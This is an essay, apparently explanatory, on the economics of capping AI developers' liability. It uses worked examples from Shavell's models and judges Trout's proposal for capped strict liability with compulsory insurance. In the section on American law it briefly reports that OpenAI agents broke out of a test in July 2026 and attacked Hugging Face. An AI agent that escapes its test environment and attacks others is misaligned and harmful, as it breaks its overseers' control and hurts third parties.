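# Capped liability and the catastrophic risks of advanced AI

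## What liability does, and what a cap changes

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. In the United States, tort law covers most accidents. It lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for damages, a sum of money that normally equals the loss. A liability cap is a statutory limit on what a liable party must pay for one event, however large the loss. Legislatures have capped liability for nuclear power and oil spills, and some scholars now propose a cap for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

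Proposals to cap liability usually require the developer, in return, to accept a stricter rule about when it must pay and to carry insurance. The package is meant to make the company bear the expected cost of a disaster (probability times harm) when it decides what to do. Whether this works depends on how liability affects a company's decisions.

### How damages enter a company's decisions

Suppose a company runs a facility with a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost strangers $300m, which is an average loss of $3m a year. For $1m a year, the company could buy a precaution that cuts the chance to 0.5% and the average loss to $1.5m. The precaution is worth buying because it saves more than it costs, but the savings go to the strangers. A company that never pays for its accidents would spend $1m and gain nothing, so it doesn't buy the precaution. If it must pay full damages, its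 average yearly cost is $3m without the precaution and $2.5m with it, so it buys the precaution.

In the general form given by the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. A company that must pay h whenever an accident happens has the same expected total cost. Minimizing that total does not necessarily minimize the risk. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected losses from 15 to 10, while high care costs 3 more and reduces them only to 8. Moderate care gives the lower total, 13 rather than 14, so a company facing full damages would choose it too.

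The argument assumes that the company looks ahead, has some idea of the odds, expects the courts to trace the harm back to it, and can pay the damages. A company without $300m is to some degree judgment-proof, and the part of the damages it could never pay does not deter it. The calculation can also understate deterrence, because it treats a 10% chance of owing $100,000 as equal to a certain bill of $10,000, while a company that dislikes big gambles would spend more than $10,000 to remove the risk.

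### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. American courts use negligence for most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Both rules lead the company in the example to buy the precaution. If a court would treat the $1m precaution as reasonable care, a company under negligence buys it to avoid liability, and owes nothing even if the accident happens. Under strict liability, the company buys it to lower its expected damages, and still owes $300m if the accident happens. The remaining risk, an expected loss of $1.5m a year, therefore falls on the strangers under negligence and on the company under strict liability.

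The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much of the activity goes on. Suppose the facility earns $2m a year before any of these costs. Under negligence, the company spends $1m on care, keeps $1m, and may well open a second site. Under strict liability, the full cost of $2.5m exceeds the earnings, so the company closes the facility. Economists distinguish care (how carefully someone does a dangerous thing) from activity level (how much of it they do). Shavell shows that negligence can produce the right level of care but too much activity. The excess matters more when more expected harm remains after due care.

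Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must work out what care was possible and what that care would have achieved. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this difference is decisive for AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, and that a duty of reasonable care requires only well-established practices. A developer that must pay for every harm has a reason to look for better practices.

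Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, by contrast, gives a qualified defence of negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. A developer that is liable for all the harm its models cause but collects only part of the good they do will build too little. Weil replies that governments can reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, without letting developers pass their risks on to strangers. The main disagreement is whether governments can target such subsidies accurately enough.

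### What the ceiling does

If the facility's liability is capped at $100m, the company expects to pay 1% of $100m, or $1m a year, without the precaution. With it, the company pays $1m for the precaution and expects to pay 0.5% of $100m in liability, for a total of $1.5m. It therefore drops the precaution, even though the cap has not made the facility any less dangerous. The break-even cap is $200m, at which halving the risk saves the company $1m, the cost of the precaution.

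Under a cap above that point, the company still takes the precaution but doesn't bear the full cost of the risk. With a $250m cap, it expects to pay $1.25m a year for a risk that costs strangers $1.5m, so the activity looks a little cheaper than it is. The company also gains nothing from measures that only reduce losses above the cap. An emergency system that held the loss to $250m instead of $300m would save the victims $50m, but the company would pay $250m either way.

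Statutes that cap liability often also include exclusive liability and compulsory insurance. Exclusive liability, also called channelling, sends all claims for an event to one party and protects the others from suit, as nuclear law does with the operator of a power plant. Victims do not have to fight over whom to sue, but the protected parties no longer fear being sued. Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to hold a set amount of liability cover before carrying on an activity. It works well with a cap because the insurer knows the largest claim it could face, and the policy makes it likely that there will be money to pay claims up to the cap.

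### Compensating victims and deterring harm

Liability is meant to compensate victims and to deter companies from harming them, but arguments about caps often mix these two purposes.

Suppose the $100m cap in the earlier example is combined with a public fund that pays whatever the company does not. After a $300m accident, the company pays $100m, the fund pays $200m, and the victims recover all their losses. But the company still skips the precaution, so the yearly chance of an accident is 1% instead of 0.5%. The average yearly cost is $2m for taxpayers and $1m for the company, and the $3m total is $500,000 more than it would be with full damages.

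Deterrence can also come without compensation. Shavell notes that if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused, and victims bore their own losses, both sides would have the right incentives. Victims would then need their own insurance.

Weil uses the distinction to criticize a well-known model for AI, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators and makes them insure up to the cap. He thinks that design makes sense only if liability is mainly a way to compensate people. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, he argues, so the law can give up some deterrence there, but nobody has an equivalent rulebook for AI. He is right that a public fund adds nothing to a company's reasons for care. But he overstates the case against caps, since a company facing a $250m cap in the example still buys the precaution. How much of the incentive remains depends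 on the size of the cap and of the losses it applies to.

### American law on AI developers in late 2026

The United States has no general statutory cap on an AI developer's liability and no settled rule of strict liability for AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute that would let injured people sue, so plaintiffs rely on older torts, above all negligence, as Och (2026) explains in *Negligence & AI*. State and federal courts are now hearing the first large batch of such suits over general-purpose models. With no general cap, a developer's liability is in principle unlimited when a plaintiff can prove carelessness and show that it caused the harm.

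Products liability, the branch of tort law for defective goods, is the closest thing to strict liability now in use. The plaintiff must show a defect in the product or its warnings, but not that the maker was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress, the first question is whether AI software counts as a "product". Many courts used to say that software did not. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with an underage user, a federal district court in Florida said that it could. The court allowed claims about design features, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but dismissed parts of the claim that were based on what the chatbot had said. It also let the plaintiff pursue Google, whose language model the chatbot allegedly used, as a component maker. None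 of the health-related suits in the briefing had been decided on the merits by August 2026.

Existing legal categories fit harm done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, less well. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not sold those agents, and Ramakrishnan lists a developer's internal use of its models among the areas that products liability struggles to reach. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, and intent is hard to attribute to a program. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. Ramakrishnan would have courts close some of this gap by letting a jury consider negligence,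 without further proof of carelessness, when a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime.

It is also unclear who should pay. A model's behaviour depends partly on the developer that trained it and partly on the business that deployed it, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents for dividing liability between them. The American Law Institute's project to draw up common-law principles on the subject, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, began in 2024 and is still under way. Members of Congress have introduced or drafted bills on some of these points.

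The Trump administration has chosen to rely on existing law. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," and he urged Congress not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability." Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations between companies, and that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm done by AI. Amodei's waiver concerns antitrust law and would not affect damages for harm. A week after the hearing, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported Bessent's view that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. President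 Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies.

Bessent's phrase describes a stricter rule than the law he is relying on. Making creators liable for whatever they build and generate would be close to strict liability, whereas under negligence a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. The administration's AI task force made an equally broad demand on October 9, when it told companies to remedy "any and all harm" from incidents involving their models, without naming a legal basis or a penalty. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), by November 12 the group was discussing legal protection for banks, energy firms and other critical services that report attacks, but not for developers.

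Critics doubt that lawsuits alone can prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, wants AI companies held liable but objects to treating liability as an argument against regulation. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits can discourage research and disclosure on which the public depends, because a developer that investigates a danger and writes it down creates evidence for a future plaintiff. A cap would reduce that effect somewhat by lowering the maximum damages, but would not remove it.

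### Rare disasters

Two features of the harm people fear from advanced AI make it harder to choose a cap than the facility example suggests. First, much of the expected harm may come from tail risk, meaning very unlikely but very large losses. Second, the losses may be correlated, striking many insured parties at once. A car insurer can count on its customers not all crashing on the same day, but a flaw in one widely used model could hit thousands of businesses in the same week, and an insurer that covered them all would face all their claims together.

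When much of the expected harm comes from rare catastrophes, a liability cap can leave a developer paying for only a small share of it. Suppose a developer's models carry, each year, a 1% chance of a $300m accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $300bn catastrophe. The accident contributes $3m a year to the expected harm and the catastrophe $30m. Under strict liability capped at $1bn, the developer would pay for the accident in full but for only a three-hundredth of the catastrophe. Its expected payments would be $3.1m a year, about 9% of the $33m in expected harm. Raising the cap to $10bn would increase that share to about 12%.

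That is still more than a careful developer would expect to pay under negligence, which is zero. It is far less than a company that could find $300bn would expect to pay under uncapped strict liability. These figures depend on the invented odds, and if extreme disasters were less likely, the same cap would cover a larger share of the expected harm. So the case for a capped regime depends on how much of the expected harm a capped payment covers when most of that harm comes from rare disasters.

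## How a firm behaves when it cannot pay for the harm it may cause

A judgment-proof firm can lose only what it has. If a company with $5bn of assets might cause $500bn of harm, insolvency limits its losses much as a liability cap would, and the limit is lower for poorer firms. A statutory cap may therefore raise or lower what a firm has at stake, depending on how rich the firm is and whether it must insure.

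### Shavell's model

The standard treatment is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Again, x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and L is the loss. A strictly liable firm with assets y pays L if it can and y if it can't, so it minimizes x + p(x) × min(L, y) instead of the expected total cost to society, x + p(x)L.

The firm increases its spending on care until one more dollar reduces its expected payments by one dollar. In symbols, −p′(x) × min(L, y) = 1, where −p′(x) is the fall in the probability of harm from that extra dollar. When y is below L, each cut in the probability reduces the firm's expected payments by less than it reduces the expected harm, so the firm spends too little on care.

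An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Let the yearly chance of a catastrophe be p(x) = 0.02/(1+x), where x is the firm's yearly spending on safety in $ millions. A firm that spends nothing runs a 2% risk. The first $1m halves that risk, and each further million reduces it by less. Let the loss be $500bn, or 500,000 in the same units. A firm that would pay for the whole loss minimizes its spending plus its expected payout, x + 10,000/(1+x), which is lowest when (1+x)² = 10,000. It spends $99m a year, and the yearly chance of catastrophe falls to 0.02%.

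A firm with $5bn and no insurance minimizes x + 100/(1+x) instead. It spends $9m a year and runs a 0.2% annual risk, ten times higher, which raises the expected harm to other people from $100m a year to $1bn. With this p(x), spending on care grows roughly with the square root of what the firm can lose, so a firm with a hundredth of the money spends about a tenth as much. A firm worth less than $50m would spend nothing.

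Shavell proves that under strict liability, firms with very few assets take no care, and that above this level care rises with assets until the firm could pay for the whole loss.

Firms that cannot pay for the harm they may cause also do too much of the dangerous activity. The $5bn firm expects to bear $19m a year ($9m of care and $10m of damages), so any project that earns more than that looks worthwhile to it. The project costs $1,009m a year when the full harm is counted. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100m of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because its expected penalty cannot exceed $100m.

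### Why such a firm does not insure

Insurance could cover the harm that a firm can't pay for, but such a firm has little reason to buy it. Shavell imagines someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full coverage, 70% of his premium would go toward the $70,000 he would not have had to pay without insurance.

Suppose the $5bn firm could buy enough cover to bring its resources up to $20bn, at a premium equal to the expected claims. Its yearly cost would rise from $19m to $39m, and almost all the benefit would go to the people it might harm. A firm that cares only about its average costs always refuses such cover. A risk-averse firm buys full cover if its assets exceed a critical level and none otherwise. Under a negligence rule, no firm in the model buys cover, because any firm worried enough about damages to insure would do better to take due care and owe nothing.

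This is the main economic argument for compulsory insurance, but the effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how much care the firm takes. If it can, and sets the premium accordingly, cover of z costs p(x)z, and the firm has the same reason to cut the risk as if it had assets of z. With full cover of $500bn, even the $5bn firm would spend $99m on care, and its premium would be $100m a year.

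If the insurer cannot observe how much care a firm takes, the premium does not depend on it, and a fully insured firm has no reason to spend anything on care. In the example, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 2%, ten times what it was without insurance. Shavell gives the case of a utility worth $200m that must buy a $1bn policy. The utility may then skip extra inspections or staff training because the insurer would not notice, whereas without the policy its own $200m would be at risk.

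### Minimum assets or compulsory cover

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways of dealing with the problem. The state can bar anyone with assets below a set amount from the activity, or it can let them take part if their assets and insurance together reach that amount.

A minimum asset rule keeps out the firms with the weakest incentives to avoid harm and doesn't change the incentives of the rest. It also keeps out some firms that should be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of damage but cause only $100,000 on average. If the rule required $2m in assets, it would exclude an owner who had less, even if he would gladly pay the $100,000.

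Under compulsory insurance, an owner needs only enough money for the premium, not the assets a minimum asset rule would require. Shavell proves that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum asset rule whenever insurers can observe how much care the owner takes. When they cannot, either policy may be better. Insurance then weakens the owner's incentive to take care, because it pays losses the owner would otherwise have paid. The premium can also weaken that incentive by reducing the assets the owner has at stake. An owner with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for cover and then faces a $1m judgment has only $170,000 left to lose.

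When a firm is large and its risk is small, paying an insurance premium barely reduces its care. Suppose the $5bn firm must bring its resources up to $20bn, and its insurer cannot see what it does. It buys about $15bn of cover for roughly $30m, which leaves $4.97bn of its own money at risk, and its spending on care falls from $9m to about $8.97m. Victims could claim four times as much money, and the catastrophe would be about as likely as before. If the policy also covered the firm's own $5bn, the firm would spend nothing on care. So when insurers know little about a firm's safety, it matters a great deal that the firm also stands to lose its own money.

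Shavell adds that financial requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. That customers understand the risk is a large assumption for some AI services. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the judgment-proof argument to young companies selling AI legal help, often to people who cannot afford a lawyer and are poorly placed to detect bad advice. In a catastrophe, most victims would not be the firm's customers, so Shavell's exception would not cover them.

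He also notes that a company, unlike a private driver, can borrow against its expected profits to pay a premium. Requiring full cover is then right, provided insurers can observe how much care the company takes. In this theory, the only reason for a ceiling below the full loss is that nobody sells enough cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20bn for one company.

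### Putting a cap on top of insolvency

A statutory cap K adds another limit on what the firm can lose. Without insurance, the firm minimizes x + p(x) × min(L, y, K), so its level of care depends on the smallest of the loss, its assets and the cap. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use one symbol for both a firm's assets and a legal cap because both limit its loss in the same way.

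If the firm must also insure up to the cap, and the insurer's premium correctly reflects how much care the firm takes, the firm's own assets no longer affect its choice of care. It takes as much care as if it faced a loss of min(L, K), the smaller of the harm and the cap. The table applies this to the $500bn catastrophe. The last column is the firm's spending on care plus the full expected harm.

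| Firm | Most it can lose | Care per year | Yearly chance | Firm's expected cost | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to pay in full, no cap | $500bn | $99m | 0.02% | $199m | $199m |
| $100bn of assets, no cap | $100bn | $44m | 0.045% | $88m | $267m |
| Any firm under a $20bn insured cap | $20bn | $19m | 0.1% | $39m | $519m |
| $5bn of assets, no insurance | $5bn | $9m | 0.2% | $19m | $1,009m |

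The insured cap halves the chance of catastrophe for the $5bn firm. It makes a catastrophe more than twice as likely for the $100bn firm, and five times as likely for a firm that could have paid in full. A $20bn cap without a duty to insure does not change the chance for the $5bn firm, which still has only $5bn to lose.

Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), defends caps on the grounds that insolvency already limits liability in practice, so a cap set well above what firms could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. In the example, this argument holds only for firms worth less than $20bn. Trout has since concluded that $20bn is not large compared with the assets of most leading developers.

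In this model, though, all of the improvement comes from the insurance. Requiring firms to hold $20bn of cover, with no cap on liability, would raise the poor firm's care just as much without changing the rich firm's. An argument for the cap therefore has to come from outside the model. The reason given in the 2024 paper is that premiums would be prohibitive without one.

A cap does more damage when care, such as emergency plans or the ability to shut a system down quickly, makes accidents smaller rather than rarer. Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 0.1% a year, and spending $x million a year cuts the loss from $400bn to $400bn/(1+x). Spending $19m a year is best. It cuts the loss to $20bn, and the spending and expected loss together come to $39m a year. A firm that spends nothing expects to pay 0.1% of the cap each year, so spending nothing is cheaper for it under any cap below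 $39bn. Under any higher cap, it spends the full $19m. A $20bn cap would therefore lead the firm to spend nothing and leave the loss at $400bn, even though the cap equals the entire loss that would remain after the best precautions.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove the general version of this all-or-nothing result. A modest cut in a liability cap can therefore remove a whole class of precautions at once.

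### Whether negligence does better

Shavell also found that negligence induces care better than strict liability when firms are short of money. A firm that takes due care owes nothing under negligence, so it saves more by taking that care than it would under strict liability. Suppose due care in the example is the efficient $99m a year. If a firm with $125bn spends less than that, its best choice is to spend $49m and expect to pay $50m in damages, which also totals $99m. Any richer firm therefore meets the standard. Under strict liability, only firms with at least $500bn take that much care.

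The result depends on which harm a careless firm has to pay for. The legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan objected in the 1980s that a negligent party is liable only for harm that its negligence caused. *Insolvency and Biased Standards* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2009) reviews the dispute. Spending $49m on precautions leaves a 0.04% chance of catastrophe and spending $99m leaves 0.02%, so half of the careless firm's accidents would have happened even if it had been careful. If courts can tell which half, the firm expects to pay only $25m in damages, and carelessness costs it $74m in total instead of $99m. It therefore still spends $49m, as it would under strict liability.

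Courts often cannot tell whether negligence caused an accident. They would probably struggle to say whether more testing would have prevented a catastrophe caused by an AI system whose workings nobody fully understands. Some courts award full damages once negligence has clearly raised the risk, and then Shavell's result holds. Stremitzer and Tabbach propose that courts instead award damages in proportion to the probability that negligence was the cause. The $125bn firm would then owe $250bn, half of the full $500bn, after every accident. That is still twice what it has, so it would lose everything each time, and taking full care would again be worth the cost.

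The comparison between strict liability and negligence also depends on whether the firm pays for care in money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that companies paying for care in cash take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also find cases where negligence does worse once courts require causation. The theory does not settle which rule is better for poor firms in general. Negligence also does not solve the activity problem, because a firm that takes due care ignores the remaining $100m a year of expected harm.

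A low cap still makes a negligence rule ineffective. Under a $20bn cap, the firm in the example faces expected costs of $39m a year if it is careless and $99m if it meets the standard, so it ignores the standard and spends $19m on care. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, show that courts could induce more care by setting a lower standard. If the standard required $39m of care, the firm would just be willing to meet it, and the chance of catastrophe would halve to 0.05%. The court would have to know how much the firm stood to lose, and this approach fails if courts can identify the accidents that care would have prevented.

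### What the model leaves out

Shavell treats care as effort, which does not use up the assets available to victims, but companies mostly pay for safety in money. T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that this gives a firm on the edge of bankruptcy a discount on care, because every dollar it spends on care is a dollar the victims cannot collect. Miceli and Segerson (2002) restate his result simply in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, where the discount equals the probability of an accident and some firms that cannot pay for the harm may even take too much care.

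For catastrophes, the discount is close to zero. The $5bn firm, with its 0.2% risk, would spend $9.001m on care instead of $9m. If a statutory cap limits the firm's liability, rather than its assets, there is no discount, because spending on care does not lower the cap.

Risk aversion is a more serious complication. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe 2007) keeps Shavell's set-up but assumes that people dislike large losses more than in proportion to their size. In one example, where the harm is 10, injurers with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than injurers with 15.6 or more. The loss would ruin an injurer who can only just pay, or nearly pay, while a rich one can absorb it fairly easily.

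This changes the comparison between firms whose assets are near the size of the loss. It gives no reassurance about a firm whose assets are a hundredth of the loss, since Friehe also finds that care still rises with assets among injurers who cannot pay for the harm.

Trout objects more broadly that the model includes only the firm's present money, not future profits, privileges lost in bankruptcy or anything else its leaders value. If the $5bn firm's owners expect $15bn of future profits that bankruptcy would wipe out, they may already behave like owners with $20bn at stake, so the benefit of an insured $20bn cap shrinks or disappears. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of young companies distort safety decisions at least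 as much as a firm's inability to pay for the harm.

That is an intuition about two unusual people, and Trout cites field studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. He makes a stronger point about the balance sheet, which is an incomplete measure of what a fast-growing company can lose. This complicates the case for a cap, because the more a company's future is worth to its owners, the more likely a cap is to lower the amount at stake.

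Firms may also deliberately shield assets from liability, as Shavell notes, and Miceli and Segerson note that they can do so through their corporate structures. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) study firms that may file for bankruptcy as soon as a major accident occurs, and that choose their finances and scale of operation accordingly. A rich parent company might put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money. Unless courts could hold the parent liable, the subsidiary would then behave like the $5bn firm in the table, and a duty to insure would be more useful than one would expect from the parent's accounts.

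### When the size of the loss varies

In the examples so far, the accident has a single size, but a developer could cause losses ranging from a few hundred million dollars to many trillions. The share of expected harm that a cap leaves out depends on how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger.

Heavy-tailed losses are often described with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is m, the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount s is (m/s)^a. A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. When a = 2, a tenfold increase in s makes this probability 100 times smaller, but when a = 1.2, it makes it only about 16 times smaller.

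The average loss is am/(a−1), provided a is above 1. To find the part of it above the cap, add up the probability that the loss reaches each further dollar beyond K. The sum (an integral of (m/s)^a from K upwards) is m^a × K^(1−a)/(a−1). Dividing by the average loss gives the share of expected loss that lies above the cap:

(m/K)^(a−1) / a

If m = $200m and K = $20bn, the cap is a hundred times the smallest loss. At a = 2, only 0.5% of the expected loss lies above the cap. The share is about 7% at a = 1.5, 33% at a = 1.2, and 57% at a = 1.1. At a = 1.2, raising the cap tenfold to $200bn would only reduce the share from 33% to 21%. A $5bn firm with no insurance would leave 44% of the expected loss unpaid at a = 1.2, so the insured cap still reduces the unpaid share, but by much less than with the fixed $500bn loss.

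The effect on safety depends on which accidents a precaution prevents. If it makes accidents of every size rarer by the same proportion, the firm behaves as if the average loss were smaller. If the firm bears only two thirds of the expected loss, and care works as in the earlier formula, accidents would be about 22% more frequent than under full liability, a fairly mild reduction in safety.

The firm has much less incentive to take precautions that prevent only the worst accidents. Losses that exceed the cap average K × a/(a−1), or $120bn at a = 1.2. The firm would pay only $20bn of that, so it gets a sixth of the benefit of preventing such an accident. Even at a = 2, where the cap seems to exclude very little, these losses average $40bn and the firm gets only half the benefit.

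When a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite because larger losses don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. The cap keeps the firm's expected payment finite, so that payment is zero as a share of the total expected loss, however high the cap is. An insurer could not set a fair premium for unlimited cover.

No real loss is infinite, so it makes sense to set a maximum, but the share of the expected loss that lies above the cap then depends on that maximum. With a = 1 and the same $20bn cap, the share is about 55% if every loss above $20tn is counted as $20tn. With a maximum of $200tn it is 62%, although the odds of every loss below $20tn are the same in both cases.

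## The case for a high cap with compulsory insurance

Supporters of a cap argue that it would make catastrophic AI risk insurable, and that a developer with a large policy and an insurer monitoring it is safer than one facing a bigger liability it could never pay. Trout made this case in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which proposes a scheme modeled on American nuclear law. Frontier developers would face strict, exclusive and capped liability, and would have to carry insurance.

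### Strict, exclusive and limited liability

These rules would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

Trout favors strict liability because the developer can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. The research he draws on finds that a business using a model can do less to prevent accidents as the model becomes more autonomous and as the gap widens between what the developer and the business know about it. A developer could still defend itself by arguing that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or let avoidable losses mount up.

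Trout added in 2025 that strict liability makes preventing accidents a more attractive way for liability insurers to reduce payouts than helping their clients win in court. Under negligence, winning in court may be cheaper, because courts tend to judge care against the industry's usual practice. An insurer that covered the whole industry might even prefer that practice to stay undemanding, since research that raised the standard would expose more of its clients to liability.

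Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The blogger aashishreddy gives the example of a model that contributes to a biological incident through several intermediate steps. aashishreddy thinks the law would need presumptions about causation, as well as disclosure rules so that courts could reconstruct the chain of events.

Exclusive liability would cut the number of lawsuits and let insurers use all the money they are willing to risk to cover one company. If victims could sue the developer, the cloud provider and the business that deployed the model, each would want its own policy, and the same insurers might have to pay under three policies for one event.

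Trout gives two reasons for the cap besides insolvency and the cost of premiums. He thinks that liability beyond some point would not lead to more care. AI may also bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, which he takes as a reason to keep premiums affordable.

### Why the insurance must be compulsory

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it may cause has little reason to insure, so a voluntary market would miss the companies that most need cover. Trout's next reason is the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. Suppose a new kind of model would cause $100m of expected harm a year, and three developers put the figure at $30m, $90m and $180m. If the model would earn $60m, only the first developer builds it, because it has underestimated the danger most. A compulsory policy priced at $100m would stop that developer, because its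 premium would be based on someone else's estimate of the harm rather than its own.

Insurers can make the same mistake, since a developer will take the cheapest quote. Trout notes that insurers usually add a charge for uncertainty, which counteracts the error. But he expects insurers competing for a new market to underprice, which is one reason he prefers a single insurer for these risks.

Compulsory insurance also prevents adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. If insurance is optional, the insurer raises its price to allow for those customers, careful developers drop out, and the price has to rise again. Requiring insurance keeps careful developers in the pool and spreads the cost more widely.

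Trout's last reason is that insurers would act as inspectors. Catastrophes are too rare for an insurer to learn from past claims, so it would have to work out how one could happen, examine the developers and advise them. Competition often discourages such work, because a rival that hasn't paid for the research can charge less. But a catastrophe policy needs so much capital that insurers would almost certainly have to pool it, and the pool would have no rivals to undercut it.

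This last reason is now the main part of Trout's argument, since he no longer regards inability to pay as the industry's main problem. He worries about overconfidence, the race for market share, and safety research that one company pays for and its rivals copy. He recommends requiring only a few leading developers to carry insurance, of about $2bn or more each. The policies could not exclude risks that insurers normally refuse, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the parent would in effect be inspecting itself.

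A $2bn insurance policy adds little to the amount at stake. In the earlier example, it would raise the total that a $5bn firm and its insurer could lose to $7bn, and the firm's spending on care from $9m a year to less than $11m. Nearly all the benefit would have to come from what the insurer learned about the firm's risks and the precautions it required.

### Whether the cap is what makes the risk insurable

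A $2bn policy pays victims at most $2bn, whether or not the law caps the developer's liability. Without a cap on liability, premiums would be prohibitive only if the law required developers to insure everything they could owe. The law therefore needs to limit how much insurance developers must buy, but it need not cap their liability at the same amount.

The required insurance could not match the cap at the level Trout has in mind, around $200bn. He estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1tn in surplus, the capital they keep against unexpected losses. One policy at the cap would expose nearly a fifth of it.

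The remaining reason to cap the liability itself is the wider benefits of AI. On this view the cap is a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because it is worth more to developers whose models could do more damage. A developer whose worst possible accident would cost $150bn gets nothing from a $200bn cap, while one whose models could cause a $2tn disaster would escape liability for $1.8tn of it. Weil prefers grants or tax credits, which could go to useful models without rewarding the most dangerous ones.

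### The $200bn figure

Trout argues that safety investment against very rare disasters is probably "inelastic", so a cap much above a figure such as $200bn would reduce the amount of AI development without making it more careful. He gives no calculation for that figure, and his 2025 article repeats the argument without a number.

An inelastic response is less than proportional, but it can still be substantial. In the earlier example of a $500bn catastrophe, care rises with roughly the square root of the amount at stake. A developer rich enough to pay in full would spend $62m a year on care under a $200bn cap, leaving a 0.032% yearly chance of catastrophe. Without the cap, it would spend $99m, leaving a 0.02% chance. Removing the cap therefore prevents more than a third of the catastrophes expected under it, even though care is inelastic. The cap still does only modest damage, since care and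 expected harm together cost $220m a year, $21m more than under full liability.

Trout would be right if useful precautions ran out. Suppose nobody knows how to spend more than $50m a year on making the system safer. The developer would spend the full $50m under any cap above about $130bn, and a higher cap would only increase its expected payments. Such a limit may well be realistic while safety research is young, but finding new precautions is also most valuable then, and a developer that must pay for the remaining risk has more reason to look for them.

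Less activity may also be the right result. At $50m of care, the expected harm in the example is $196m a year, and a developer under a $200bn cap would expect to pay only $78m of it. A higher cap would make the developer pay for more of the harm that others would otherwise bear. The drop in activity is a loss to society only if the models do enough good for people who don't pay for them, so this argument too depends on the wider benefits of AI.

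For some companies, $200bn also fails Trout's own test that the cap should be well above what the developer could pay. He reported in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. The cap could reduce how much such companies stand to lose.

A cap fixed in dollars also goes out of date. With 3% inflation, $200bn would be worth about $111bn in today's money after twenty years. Growth in the danger could matter more. If the possible loss in the example doubled to $1tn, the best amount to spend on care would rise from $99m to $140m, but a developer under the cap would still spend $62m. Legislators could index the cap to prices or tie it to the scale of a developer's operations, as Trout suggests for the insurance requirement if it were extended to smaller companies. Neither adjustment would keep up with a sudden jump in what models can do, so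 the law would also need a regulator with power to raise the cap or a deadline for Congress to review it.

### A tower of payers

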